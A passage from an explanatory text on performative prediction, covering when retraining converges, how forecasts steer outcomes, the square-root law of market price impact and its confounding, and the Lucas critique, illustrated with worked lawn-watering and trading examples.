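Retraining will never find this forecast. If the service published 6, the readings would have a mean of 7, and the service would conclude that 7 was better because its error on those readings would have been 18 instead of 19. But once the service publishes 7, the mean falls to 6.5, the variance rises to 21, and the risk is 21.25.

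### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions, each with a number attached.

Strong convexity with constant γ requires that the loss, as a function of the parameters, curve upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. There is then one best model for any given data, and a small change in the data cannot move that model far. Smoothness with constant β requires that the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters change by at most β when a data point or the parameters change by one unit. Sensitivity with constant ε limits how strongly people respond to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

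Retraining provably converges if ε < γ/β. Two models one unit apart produce data that differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the two refitted models are at most εβ/γ apart. If that ratio is below 1, each round brings the models closer to each other and to the stable point.

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. With constant variance, ε is 0.5 for the first gardener and 1.5 for the second. The distance from the stable forecast therefore halves every month for the first gardener (3.33, 1.67, 0.83) and grows by half for the second (6, 9, 13.5). Convergence is exact only in the limit, so in practice one stops retraining when the updates fall below some threshold, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. The first gardener's forecast is within 0.01 of its final value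 after nine retrainings.

Perdomo and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that retraining can fail when any one of these conditions is missing. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond. It can also alternate between two values if the slope of the loss changes abruptly. If ε is too large, the model's parameters can grow without limit. In the borderline case where the outcome is always 1 + θ, no stable model exists.

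A sudden response can also prevent any forecast from coming true. Suppose a gardener waters a lawn fully when its forecast moisture is below 5 and not at all otherwise, and the moisture is 8 with watering and 2 without. Any forecast below 5 then leads to a moisture of 8, and any other forecast leads to 2, so no forecast is correct. Simon's argument doesn't apply because the outcome jumps from 8 to 2 when the forecast reaches 5, skipping the point where the two would be equal.

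A stable model is not necessarily a good one, but a second theorem by Perdomo and colleagues limits how far it can be from optimal. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in a data point, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, so the two nearly coincide when people respond weakly to the model. Searching for the optimum directly can be harder than finding a stable model, because PR(θ) may curve downward even when the loss curves upward.

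### The loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts default from ten features, using credit records from a public data set for 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could alter three features: the number of open credit lines, how much of their credit they used, and the number of real-estate loans.

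Each applicant wants a low score, but moving a feature reduces their utility by the squared distance moved divided by 2ε. Their best response is to shift each alterable feature by ε times its coefficient in the model, in the direction that lowers the score. The shift doesn't change whether the applicant defaults, so it makes the features misleading. A bank that anticipated this response would choose the performatively optimal classifier. Game theorists would call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and knows how the other will reply.

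Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a version with only two features, both of which could be altered, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small.

The theorem covers only one of the values of ε tested in the retraining experiment, 0.01. The penalty that made the loss strongly convex gave γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below 0.027. The features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 an applicant facing a coefficient of 1 shifts that feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which a bank would hardly notice. However, the condition is sufficient for convergence, not necessary. When Perdomo and colleagues took a single gradient step per round instead of refitting completely, the process converged for small ε, even though none of their values met the stricter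 condition in their theorem for that method.

The experiment confirms the mathematics more than it tests the framework, because a formula determined the applicants' behaviour. Real applicants would differ in how well they understood the classifier and in what they were able to change.

### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters rules out neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the data as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is reasonable because an applicant reacts to her score and never sees the weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, a condition that squared error meets.

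In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how people respond. They measure the difference between distributions by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if a case can occur under one model but not under another. The loan applicants could violate this limit by shifting to values that nobody had before. Mofakhami and colleagues instead simulate people who resubmit: a case that the model rejects gets a fresh draw of its alterable features from the original population, much as someone might reword a post that a social-media filter has blocked. They report that networks trained on real data, with shifts simulated this way, reach stable classifiers. Their theorem guarantees convergence to a unique set of predictions only if averaging two of the available models always gives another available model. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property and are guaranteed only to converge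 to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier.

### When people respond strongly

All of these guarantees require the outcome to respond only weakly to the forecast. Several papers from 2026 study what can be done without that condition, and the second gardener is a convenient test case.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies cases in which the average outcome is a fixed component plus some multiple of the prediction. Both gardeners fit this description, with a fixed component of 10 and multiples of −0.5 and −1.5. One of his remedies is to add a penalty on large predictions. If the service adds θ² to the squared error, each retraining gives half the observed mean:

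new θ = (10 − 1.5 × old θ) / 2

Starting from 10, this gives −2.5, 6.88 and −0.16, and eventually converges to 2.86. That forecast is wrong, since the mean moisture at θ = 2.86 is 5.71. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also warns that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points. Hardt answers that one can recover the unpenalized stable point from the penalized one if one knows how strongly people respond.

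The second gardener's case also shows how to calculate the strength of his response and the stable forecast from two rounds of retraining, even when retraining diverges. His first three forecasts were 10, −5 and 17.5. The strength of his response is the second change divided by the first, 22.5 / (−15) = −1.5. The fixed component is then −5 + 1.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable forecast is 10 / (1 + 1.5) = 4. The service could have published 4 in the fourth month.

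This works because the response is exactly linear and constant over time. If a dry spell lowered the fixed component from 10 to 8 before the third forecast, the service would see 10, −5 and 15.5, estimate a response of −1.37, and publish 3.66, when the correct figure would now be 3.2. Hardt acknowledges that two rounds no longer identify the response if the environment changes between them.

He concludes more broadly that repeated retraining leads a recommendation system to rank items by quality, even if clicks are 90% the result of the platform's own ranking and 10% the result of an item's quality. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 rounds leave about a tenth of the initial error. But his own formula for unequal influence shows that this conclusion depends on the platform influencing every item equally. Suppose one video's watch time is 1.0 minutes plus 0.5 times the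 predicted watch time, and another's is 0.8 minutes plus 0.8 times the prediction. The stable predictions are 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 minutes and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 minutes, so the worse video, which has the smaller fixed component, ranks first.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If 10% of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's error shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to it in the same proportions, the error falls much more slowly, roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Reducing it to a tenth would then take on the order of ten billion rounds. The calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it ignores sampling error, which could increase the error further by losing rare kinds of text.

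For more complicated responses there is probably no efficient general method. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small margin, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for either problem. This is true even for a quadratic loss and a linear response when every parameter is confined to a range, such as 0 to 1, because finding the stable point then includes working out which parameters end up at a limit. The result is consistent with Hardt's two-step method because, without such limits, the stable point of a linear response is the solution of a set of linear equations.

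Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use a no-regret algorithm, which updates its model after every case and whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case, so it also covers cases that come from people who react to the model. The forecaster then picks at random from all the models the algorithm has produced. This mixture is stable, whatever D(θ) looks like, in the sense that no single model would have done appreciably better on the resulting data.

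Forecasts can be stable in this sense and still be inaccurate, as the gardener with a cutoff at 5 shows. If the service starts at 8 and then publishes the average of all past outcomes instead of only the latest, its forecasts run 8, 2, 5, 4, 5, 4.4, 5, and approach 5. The moisture keeps alternating between 2 and 8, so the service is wrong by about three points every day. No constant forecast would have a lower error on that record, and none would do better if the service published it instead.

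Cutoffs like this are common where people act on predictions. Farina and Perdomo cite research on Wisconsin public schools, where students with a low predicted chance of graduating may get extra help. They report that the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Using a random mixture of models there would make the system stable, but two identical students could receive different scores.

Random mixtures also used to require many models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of releases to about d × log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is the permitted excess loss. Their method requires a convex loss but not the older assumption of a weak, smooth response, which they call "patently false in practice". They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the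 tolerance is small. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 6,900 releases, ignoring constants. They note that a large platform may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 releases a year, the process would take about 190 years.

### The unknown response

The distribution map is the framework's weakest part in practice because hardly anyone knows it. Retraining doesn't require knowing it, since each round uses only the data that the current model has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can also test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and checking whether it outperforms the one in use. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

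No such test exists for optimality. While the service publishes 6.67, its readings don't show that 6 would have a lower risk. The service could find out by publishing 6 for a month, but a model with thousands of parameters has too many alternatives to try, and some might harm people. The guarantee that stable and optimal models are close doesn't help much either, because it depends on ε, which is a property of the same unknown map.

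The basic framework also assumes that D(θ) depends only on the model now in use. A gardener who has seen several bad forecasts may stop reading them, and the same forecast of 6.67 will then no longer produce a moisture of 6.67. Researchers have extended the framework to populations with a memory and to several forecasters at once, and Farina and Perdomo's result on random mixtures covers both. The basic framework also treats every change in the data as an effect of the model, but a forecaster who sees the average moisture fall may be unable to tell whether the forecast or the weather caused it.

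### Accuracy by steering

Even with a known map, low performative risk would not show that a model understands the world well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of achieving it. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Then

PR(θ) = (loss of θ on data from D(φ)) + (loss of θ on data from D(θ) − loss of θ on data from D(φ))

The first part measures learning, or how well the new model fits the world as it is. The second measures steering, or how much the new model reduces the loss by changing the world. If the moisture service changes its forecast from 6.67 to 6, the loss on existing data rises from 20 to 20.44, because 6 fits those readings worse. The change in the gardener's behaviour then lowers the loss by 1.44, to 19, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

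A self-fulfilling forecast is a clearer case. Perdomo and colleagues discuss a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five the forecast rises.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
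| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but only because it raised the chance from 70% to 75%. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no fault with it. The optimal forecast overstates the chance by nearly seven points, but it has the lowest error because it makes the coin's outcome more certain and so easier to predict.

A bank can have a good prediction record even if its interest rates cause some of the defaults it predicts. So can a hospital that bases treatment decisions on its own risk scores. A video platform can reduce its prediction error by learning what viewers like or by narrowing what they watch until it is easy to predict, and the error rate alone doesn't show which happened. Finding out would require knowing what people would have done under a different model, which the platform's own records may not contain.

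A low error also doesn't mean that the forecast's effect on the outcome is in anyone's interest. If the grass grows best at an average moisture of 8, the forecast that would get the gardener to keep it there is 4. But that forecast has a performative risk of 12 + 16 = 28, so a service that chose its forecasts by squared error would choose 6 instead.

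## A trader whose own orders move the price

The moisture service affected the lawn only because the gardener read its forecast. A trading firm can keep a forecast secret and still change the outcome, because it has to buy or sell to profit from it. Suppose a trader's signal, a quantity she uses to forecast a price change, points to a 0.30% rise in a share's price. Buying a few shares will not affect the outcome. If she buys a large part of what is on sale, she drives up the price she pays, and some or all of the expected gain goes to the sellers. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause.

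### How an order moves a price

Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. A trader who orders 500 shares at the best available price takes the first two lots and half of the third. She pays $585.99 on average, and her order raises the cheapest remaining offer by 16 cents. An order for 700 shares would have raised it by 95 cents, because nobody is offering shares between $586.10 and $586.89.

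New sellers may fill that gap within seconds. But other people draw conclusions from the purchase. Suppose a share is worth either $101 or $99, with equal probability, that 30% of orders come from people who know which, and that the rest are equally likely to be purchases or sales. An order is then a purchase with probability 0.65 if the share is worth $101 and 0.35 if it is worth $99, so a dealer who sees a purchase should raise the price from $100 to $100.30. An uninformed buyer raises the price just as much, since the dealer can't tell which buyers are informed.

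In a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, a market maker sees only the total of informed and uninformed orders and moves the price in proportion to it. An order's price impact is therefore linear in its size, and it is permanent because it reflects information.

Real impact is at least partly temporary. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, cite measurements of large orders in which the impact falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times its duration. Researchers disagree about whether any of it lasts. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, describe the observed decay as heading towards zero, whereas some older models include a permanent part. This is hard to settle because a remainder of 0.1% is tiny compared with daily price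 changes from other causes.

### The square-root law

A fund that wants a large position seldom sends one large order. It splits the purchase, called a metaorder, into many small child orders and sends them over minutes or hours. The average impact of a metaorder approximately follows the square-root law:

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder and V is the number the whole market trades in a day. The daily volatility σ is the standard deviation of the price change over a day, and Y is a constant, usually not far from 1. Impact is the percentage price change from just before the first child order to just after the last, positive if the price moves in the direction of the trade.

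If Y is 1 and σ is 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.20%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.40%. The tenth million shares raise the price only about a sixth as much as the first million. The formula does not include the speed of the purchase, and Bouchaud and colleagues stress that a fund that buys the same total ten times as fast has roughly the same impact. The law does not hold in every trading system, however. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, point out that impact in equity auctions is zero at first and then linear.

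The most thorough test of the square-root law uses data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Public records do not show who placed an order, so outsiders usually can't tell which child orders belong together. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), the exchange gave Sato and Kanazawa records with account identifiers for every order from 2012 to 2019. They treated successive market orders by one trader in one direction as a metaorder, and fitted impact to a power of Q. Under the law, the exponent is 0.5.

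They obtained 2,299 estimates, one for each liquid stock in each of two periods. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Then they simulated prices that follow an exact square root, kept the real order times, and ran the same estimation. The average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Their method evidently gives slightly low estimates, and nearly all of the variation between stocks is sampling noise. The corrected average is 0.500. A separate fit for each of 1,293 active traders gave an average of 0.493, though with much more scatter.

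This is strong evidence about the exponent on one exchange. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, adds a weaker test on Apple shares, using metaorders reconstructed from anonymous data. The square root fitted better than a straight line, but he fixed the exponent at 0.5 instead of estimating it. The constant Y is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa find an average of 0.84 across stocks, while Nigmatulin and colleagues take 0.5 as typical of real markets. Values of Y are hard to compare because studies measure volatility differently, and some use the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices.

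### Rival explanations of the law

*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on why the square-root law holds. Sato and Kanazawa reject two proposed explanations, which both derive the exponent from how metaorders vary in size or length. The exponent should then differ between stocks along with that variation, but in the Tokyo data the two are uncorrelated.

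The latent order book model explains the law mechanically. Many people would sell at a higher price but have not yet placed an order. Suppose that the volume of these unplaced offers is zero at the current price and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so that it is k × x at a distance x. Raising the price by an amount I then uses up all the volume between 0 and I:

Q = k × I² / 2, and so I = √(2Q/k)

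Buyers meet more resistance the further they push the price, so impact grows more slowly than the order. But the model yields a square root only for fairly large orders. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, note that in real data this relationship begins at volumes about 300 times smaller than the model implies. For smaller orders, according to Bouchaud and colleagues, the model makes impact depend on speed. A fund that bought ten times as fast would have about 3.2 times the impact. That effect would be too large to miss, but it does not appear in the data.

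In other theories, the market responds to the information an order may contain. Maitrier and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, which produced artificial metaorders made of child orders from unrelated people. The impact of these artificial metaorders followed the same square-root law, and Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is mechanical. The result shows that the law doesn't depend on what a particular buyer knows. But it may not rule out inference by the rest of the market, since other traders can't see identities either and may treat any run of purchases as possibly informed.

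A newer account, Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), starts from the fact that price changes are hard to predict from past ones. If this is true both with and without a given investor, the steps that the investor's trades add to the price must be uncorrelated. Variances of uncorrelated steps add up, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the spread of the impact, not its average. For example, the sum of n coin flips, counted as +1 or −1, has a typical size of √n but an average of zero. Bonart anticipates this objection, arguing that the market learns to recognize an investor's continuing stream of metaorders. In that case, an isolated metaorder might not obey the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues say this doesn't seem to match the data at their firm, Capital Fund Management, but add that they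 need to look again.

*Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removes parts of a simulated market and finds that the square-root law requires both traders who split their orders and others who keep replacing the offers that these orders use up. A real market may produce the same curve in other ways.

### How much of a signal a trader can use

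The earlier trader's signal forecasts a 0.30% rise. For this example, we assume that Y is 1, daily volatility is 2%, and the market trades $100 million of the share in a day. We also assume that the forecast rise comes after she has finished buying, and that she can then sell everything at 0.30% above the starting price without pushing the price down. There are no fees, there is no gap between buying and selling prices, and no rival has found the same signal.

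Write q for Q/V. By the end of the purchase she has raised the price by 2% × √q, but she bought the earlier shares for less. The average of √x for x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so her average cost is two thirds of the final impact, and

profit per dollar = 0.30% − (2/3) × 2% × √q

| Purchase, as share of daily volume | Final impact | Average cost | Profit per dollar | Total profit | Profit if impact is ignored |
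|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.17% | $1,667 | $3,000 |
| 2.25% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.10% | $2,250 | $6,750 |
| 5.06% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0 | 0 | $15,188 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.42% | −0.12% | −$12,164 | $30,000 |

Her total profit is highest when she buys 2.25% of daily volume. At that point her own buying has raised the price by the full 0.30%, so another share would cost more than she could sell it for. If she buys about 5.1%, she makes no profit, even though the signal was right.

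The assumption about selling favors the trader. If her sales pushed the price down as much as her purchases pushed it up, her most profitable purchase would be 0.56% of daily volume and would earn $563.

The best size is (forecast rise / Yσ)², so it is sensitive to errors in Y. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, in *The cost of mis-specifying price impact*, study traders who buy too much or too little because their impact model is wrong. In this example, buying too much is much worse. If the trader believes Y is 0.5 when it is 1, she buys 9% of daily volume and loses $9,000. If she believes Y is 2, she buys 0.56% and still earns $1,125, half the maximum.

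### Why a backtest misses the cost

A backtest tests a trading rule on past market data. In its simplest form, a program goes through the recorded prices, buys whenever the rule's conditions are met, and fills each order at the recorded price. It would produce the last column of the table, where profit grows in proportion to the order and never turns into a loss. The trader's order was never placed in the recorded market, so the prices don't include its effect. A better backtest adds an estimated impact to each trade, but that estimate has to come from another source.

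The trader's past data describe a market in which nobody took the action she is considering, so, like the gardener, she would not be helped by more data of the same kind. But while the gardener's hose did not affect the rain, the trader's order affects the very price she is trying to forecast. Under the separation rule, this means that no choice of inputs can guarantee a stable prediction.

Unlike the person looking at the lawn, who didn't know about the hose, the trader knows the size of her own order. If she also knows how the market responds, she can add her order's impact on the price to her forecast or trade less.

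### Mistaking the signal for impact

A firm can try to learn the market's response from its own trading records. This leads to the opposite error, because traders buy when they expect a rise. The graph has three arrows:

signal → order

signal → price

order → price

The information behind the signal is a confounder because it affects both the firm's purchases and the price. A record of purchases followed by higher prices therefore mixes the effect of the purchases with the rises the signal predicted. *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, an article on Risk.net, describes how this makes trades look more expensive than they are, so the firm trades too little.

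The error can grow if the firm keeps refitting its model. Suppose the trader buys in the morning, the forecast rise of 0.30% comes in the afternoon, and her impact fades overnight, before she sells. She treats the whole day's price change as the impact of her order, estimates Y from it, and uses the estimate to size her next purchase.

| Round | Her estimate of Y | Purchase, as share of daily volume | Price change that day | Profit |
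|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.25% | 0.60% | $2,250 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.56% | 0.45% | $1,125 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.40% | $583 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.14% | 0.375% | $352 |

She starts with the correct value, and each refit raises her estimate by exactly 1. The smaller her order, the larger the share of the day's rise that it didn't cause. Like the second gardener's retraining, hers never converges, but her forecasts stay accurate and only the estimated cost keeps growing. Measuring the price change only up to her last order would solve the problem in this example, but not in a real market if the rise her signal predicts happens while she is still buying.

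Thumm and Chen measured the bias in an artificial market where hidden information drives both orders and prices. Regressing price on order flow overstated the true effect by 68% when the information had its strongest influence on prices. When it had none, the regression understated the effect by 43%, because it measured the response to fluctuating orders, while the true effect was that of sustained orders. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible estimate may still come from a flawed regression.

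They also trained a neural network on many such markets, with and without an intervention, and it came much closer to the true effect when confounding was strong. But they state that order flow and prices alone do not identify the effect if the information is hidden. The network learns the rest from its training markets, so applying it to real markets means assuming that they work in a similar way. On real trades in cryptocurrencies and Nasdaq shares, its outputs were consistent with impact, but nobody knows what the prices would have been without those trades.

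### Orders placed at random

The trader can stop her signal from affecting her orders by tossing a coin, as one of the gardeners did. She buys 1% of daily volume on heads and sells 1% on tails. Each time she records the price change, counting a rise as positive if she bought and a fall as positive if she sold. The market's other movements are as likely to go with her trade as against it, so they average out over many trades and leave her impact of 0.20%.

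Measuring her impact takes many trades. If she measures over a full day, each observation has a standard deviation of about 2%, so the average of n trades has a standard error of 2%/√n. After 400 trades the standard error is 0.10%, half the size of the impact. At $1,333 a trade, those 400 trades cost about $533,000, over 200 times the most her signal earns in a day. A standard error of 0.02% would require 10,000 trades. Measuring over minutes instead of a day would reduce the noise and the number of trades needed, but would miss any slower price response.

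Kevin Webster and Nicholas Westray propose a method that needs fewer random trades. A firm's many ordinary trades give a precise but biased estimate of price impact, while its few random trades give an unbiased but noisy one. Their method, causal regularization, fits the impact model to the ordinary trades with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients, and uses the random trades only to set the strength of the penalty. Statisticians normally use such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty counteracts confounding. Fewer random trades are presumably enough because they are used to set one penalty instead of estimating many coefficients. If the model had only one coefficient, choosing the penalty would amount to estimating that coefficient from the random trades alone.

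Webster and Westray (2025) say in *Getting More for Less* that the method also works in reverse, to estimate a signal's strength when its impact is unknown. They developed it with simulated data, and according to the Risk.net article, nobody had yet tested it in live trading.

### Markets inside a computer

A firm that doesn't want to pay for experiments in the market can run them in a simulator. Balch and colleagues compared two kinds of simulator in 2019. In market replay, a program feeds a day's recorded orders into an artificial exchange and inserts the trader's orders among them. The researchers inserted purchases twice the size of the best offer. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged.

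In the other simulator, 100 simple agents placed partly random orders around their estimates of the share's value. Balch and colleagues ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so the difference between the two prices was the order's impact. This time the price settled at a new level. One reason is that the agents who had sold to the trader held fewer shares and valued further shares differently. Balch and colleagues don't say which simulator is more realistic, since nobody can rerun a real trading day without the order. The lasting impact agreed better with existing models, but it came from agents whose behaviour the researchers had programmed.

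Newer simulators learn trading behaviour from data. A generative order-book model takes a stream of order messages and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. When someone inserts an order into the stream, it can affect the orders the model generates next. It is uncertain whether this effect matches how real traders would respond, because the training data contain only orders that people had their own reasons to place.

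Some results look encouraging. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (Bodor and Carlier, 2025) split an order into ten child orders and found an impact exponent of 0.55. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on about 32 billion order events in 800 Chinese stocks, then inserted metaorders at 0.1% to 1% of market volume over five simulated minutes. The exponents were 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales, although nobody had programmed a square-root relationship into the model.

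Nigmatulin and colleagues ran a harder test, which all their models failed. They inserted metaorders of 100 child orders, at about 10% of the market orders, into five generative models for each of five Nasdaq stocks. To separate the models' reactions from the mechanics of the exchange, they repeated every run with the inserted orders left out of the model's input but still filled by the exchange. In all 25 combinations of model and stock, the impact was at least three times as large when the model's input included the orders. The models had therefore learned some response to trading, whereas a plain replay of the recorded orders produced no measurable impact law.

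Impact in the models was too large and grew too steeply with order size, with exponents from 0.63 to 1.21. On shares of the chip maker AMD, the constant Y was between 2.2 and 8.6, four to seventeen times the value that Nigmatulin and colleagues take as realistic. On the one stock missing from the training data, Y reached about 50. The impact also did not fade convincingly. In four of the five models, AMD's price was further from its starting point some time after the last child order than when that order went in. The fifth model's price did fall back, but it drifted heavily even when nobody had inserted any orders.

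These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who used smaller and shorter metaorders, another model and another country's stocks. But an exponent near 0.5 is limited evidence that a simulator is realistic, because it doesn't show whether the impact has the right size or whether it fades. A simulator with the right exponent and a Y of 4 would lead the trader in the example to buy a sixteenth of the best amount.

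Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the models' short memory. Their models use the last 500 to 4,000 messages, and a metaorder in AMD spans about 40,000, so the original price drops out of a model's input long before the order ends. Versions with the longer memory did no better, though even these covered only a tenth of the metaorder. Confounding may also contribute. If informed buyers in the training data bought before prices rose, a model that learned to continue such sequences would generate a rise after any purchase, including one that somebody inserted for no reason.

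Models that produced realistic data did not reliably produce realistic price impact. On Microsoft shares, the models whose messages looked most like the real stream tended to have impact exponents furthest from 0.5. With only five models this could be chance, and the relation differed between stocks, but the results give no reason to assume that a simulator with realistic output also gets price impact right.

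One way to avoid learning the response from order flow is to build a description of impact into the market generator, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) does. A trader can practise there at a realistic cost if the description is right, but the generator can't test whether it is. Wang and Ventre (2026), in *DiffLOB*, call existing generative models "fundamentally passive" and train theirs to produce order books for a chosen market regime, such as high volatility or a rising trend. That is different from predicting how the market responds to a trader's own orders, because order books in a rising market may not look as they would if one trader's purchases had caused the rise.

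### When a trade changes the company

In all these cases the trader affects the price but not the company. *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) studies what happens when managers learn from the share price.

Suppose a company whose shares trade at $100 plans to buy a competitor. A speculator has worked out that the deal will reduce the value of the shares to $80. She sells short, meaning that she sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, and her selling pushes the price down so that she receives $95 on average. If the deal goes ahead, she makes $15 a share. But the managers may take the falling price as a warning and cancel. If her selling leads them to do so, the shares are worth $100 again and she loses $5 on each, even though she was right about the deal.

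If the speculator instead learns that the deal would raise the value to $120, she makes $15 by buying at an average of $105, and her buying encourages the managers to go ahead. Whether the news is good or bad, her trade helps the managers make the better decision, which raises the company's value. This benefits a speculator who owns shares and harms one who has sold them short. It does not harm an owner who sells only some of her shares, because the rest gain in value.

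Edmans and colleagues conclude that speculators may choose not to trade on bad news, even with unlimited money and no restrictions on short selling. In the model, other traders can't fully infer the bad news from the lack of selling, because they don't know whether an informed speculator exists. Bad news therefore reaches the price more slowly than good news, and companies carry out some projects that they would have cancelled if the price had reflected more of the bad news.

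The main example is Coca-Cola's attempt to buy Quaker Oats in November 2000. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% on the day the talks became public and another 2% the next day, when the board rejected the deal. They rose 8% the day after that. By then, someone who sold short at the end of the first day would have lost about 6%, while someone who sold short just before the news would still have been ahead by nearly 3%. It is uncertain whether the board acted because of the share price.

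A large-sample study by Luo (2005), cited by Edmans and colleagues, supports part of this mechanism. It found that companies are more likely to cancel an acquisition if the market reacts badly to it. Speculators who hold back are much harder to study because trading records don't show the sales they decided against.

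## People who learn the rule and adapt

A trader whose orders move the price knows what orders she is placing. It is harder to allow for other people who change their behaviour once they learn the rule someone is following. Suppose an employer without a rain gauge pays his outdoor staff a bonus every morning the lawn is wet. When nobody waters the lawn, 320 mornings in 1,000 qualify, and it has rained on 285 of them. Then the staff work out the rule, and one of them gets up early each day to hose the lawn. The employer now pays on all 1,000 mornings, though it has rained on only 300. The share of bonuses that follow rain falls from 89% to 30%, as it did with the gardener, but here the rule caused the watering. If the employer dropped the bonus, a wet lawn would become good evidence of rain again.

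### Relations that hold while nobody interferes

Economists discussed this problem long before computer scientists took up causal graphs. Ragnar Frisch in 1938 and Trygve Haavelmo in 1944 asked how much a statistical relation in an economy depends on everything else staying the same. A relation is autonomous to the degree that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

Haavelmo gave the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed, and a driver can use it to choose a speed. But the relation depends on the engine, the tyres and the road, and may fail as soon as one of them changes. The blog post *Gears vs Behavior* describes an imaginary gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. A model fitted to hundreds of thousands of readings predicts the wheel's rotation almost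 perfectly, but it fails when someone throws a switch that disconnects the gears.

On the lawn, P(wet | rain) is more autonomous than P(rain | wet), because it survives a rainier season, though not the gardener's hose.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas used this idea to criticize the large statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. The coefficients in such a model summarize decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend partly on the policy people expect. A new policy can therefore change the coefficients that the planner used to forecast its effect.

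Suppose that output rises by half a point for each point of inflation that people did not expect:

output gain = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

One possible reason is that firms and workers agree wages in advance, so an unexpected rise in prices makes it more profitable to hire. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and people expect 2%. A statistician who records only inflation and output will find that

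output gain = 0.5 × inflation − 1

A planner who sets inflation at 6% therefore forecasts a gain of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 points. He gets it in the first year if the policy surprises everyone. If people then close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, the gain disappears.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
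| 2 | 6% | 4% | 2 | 1 |
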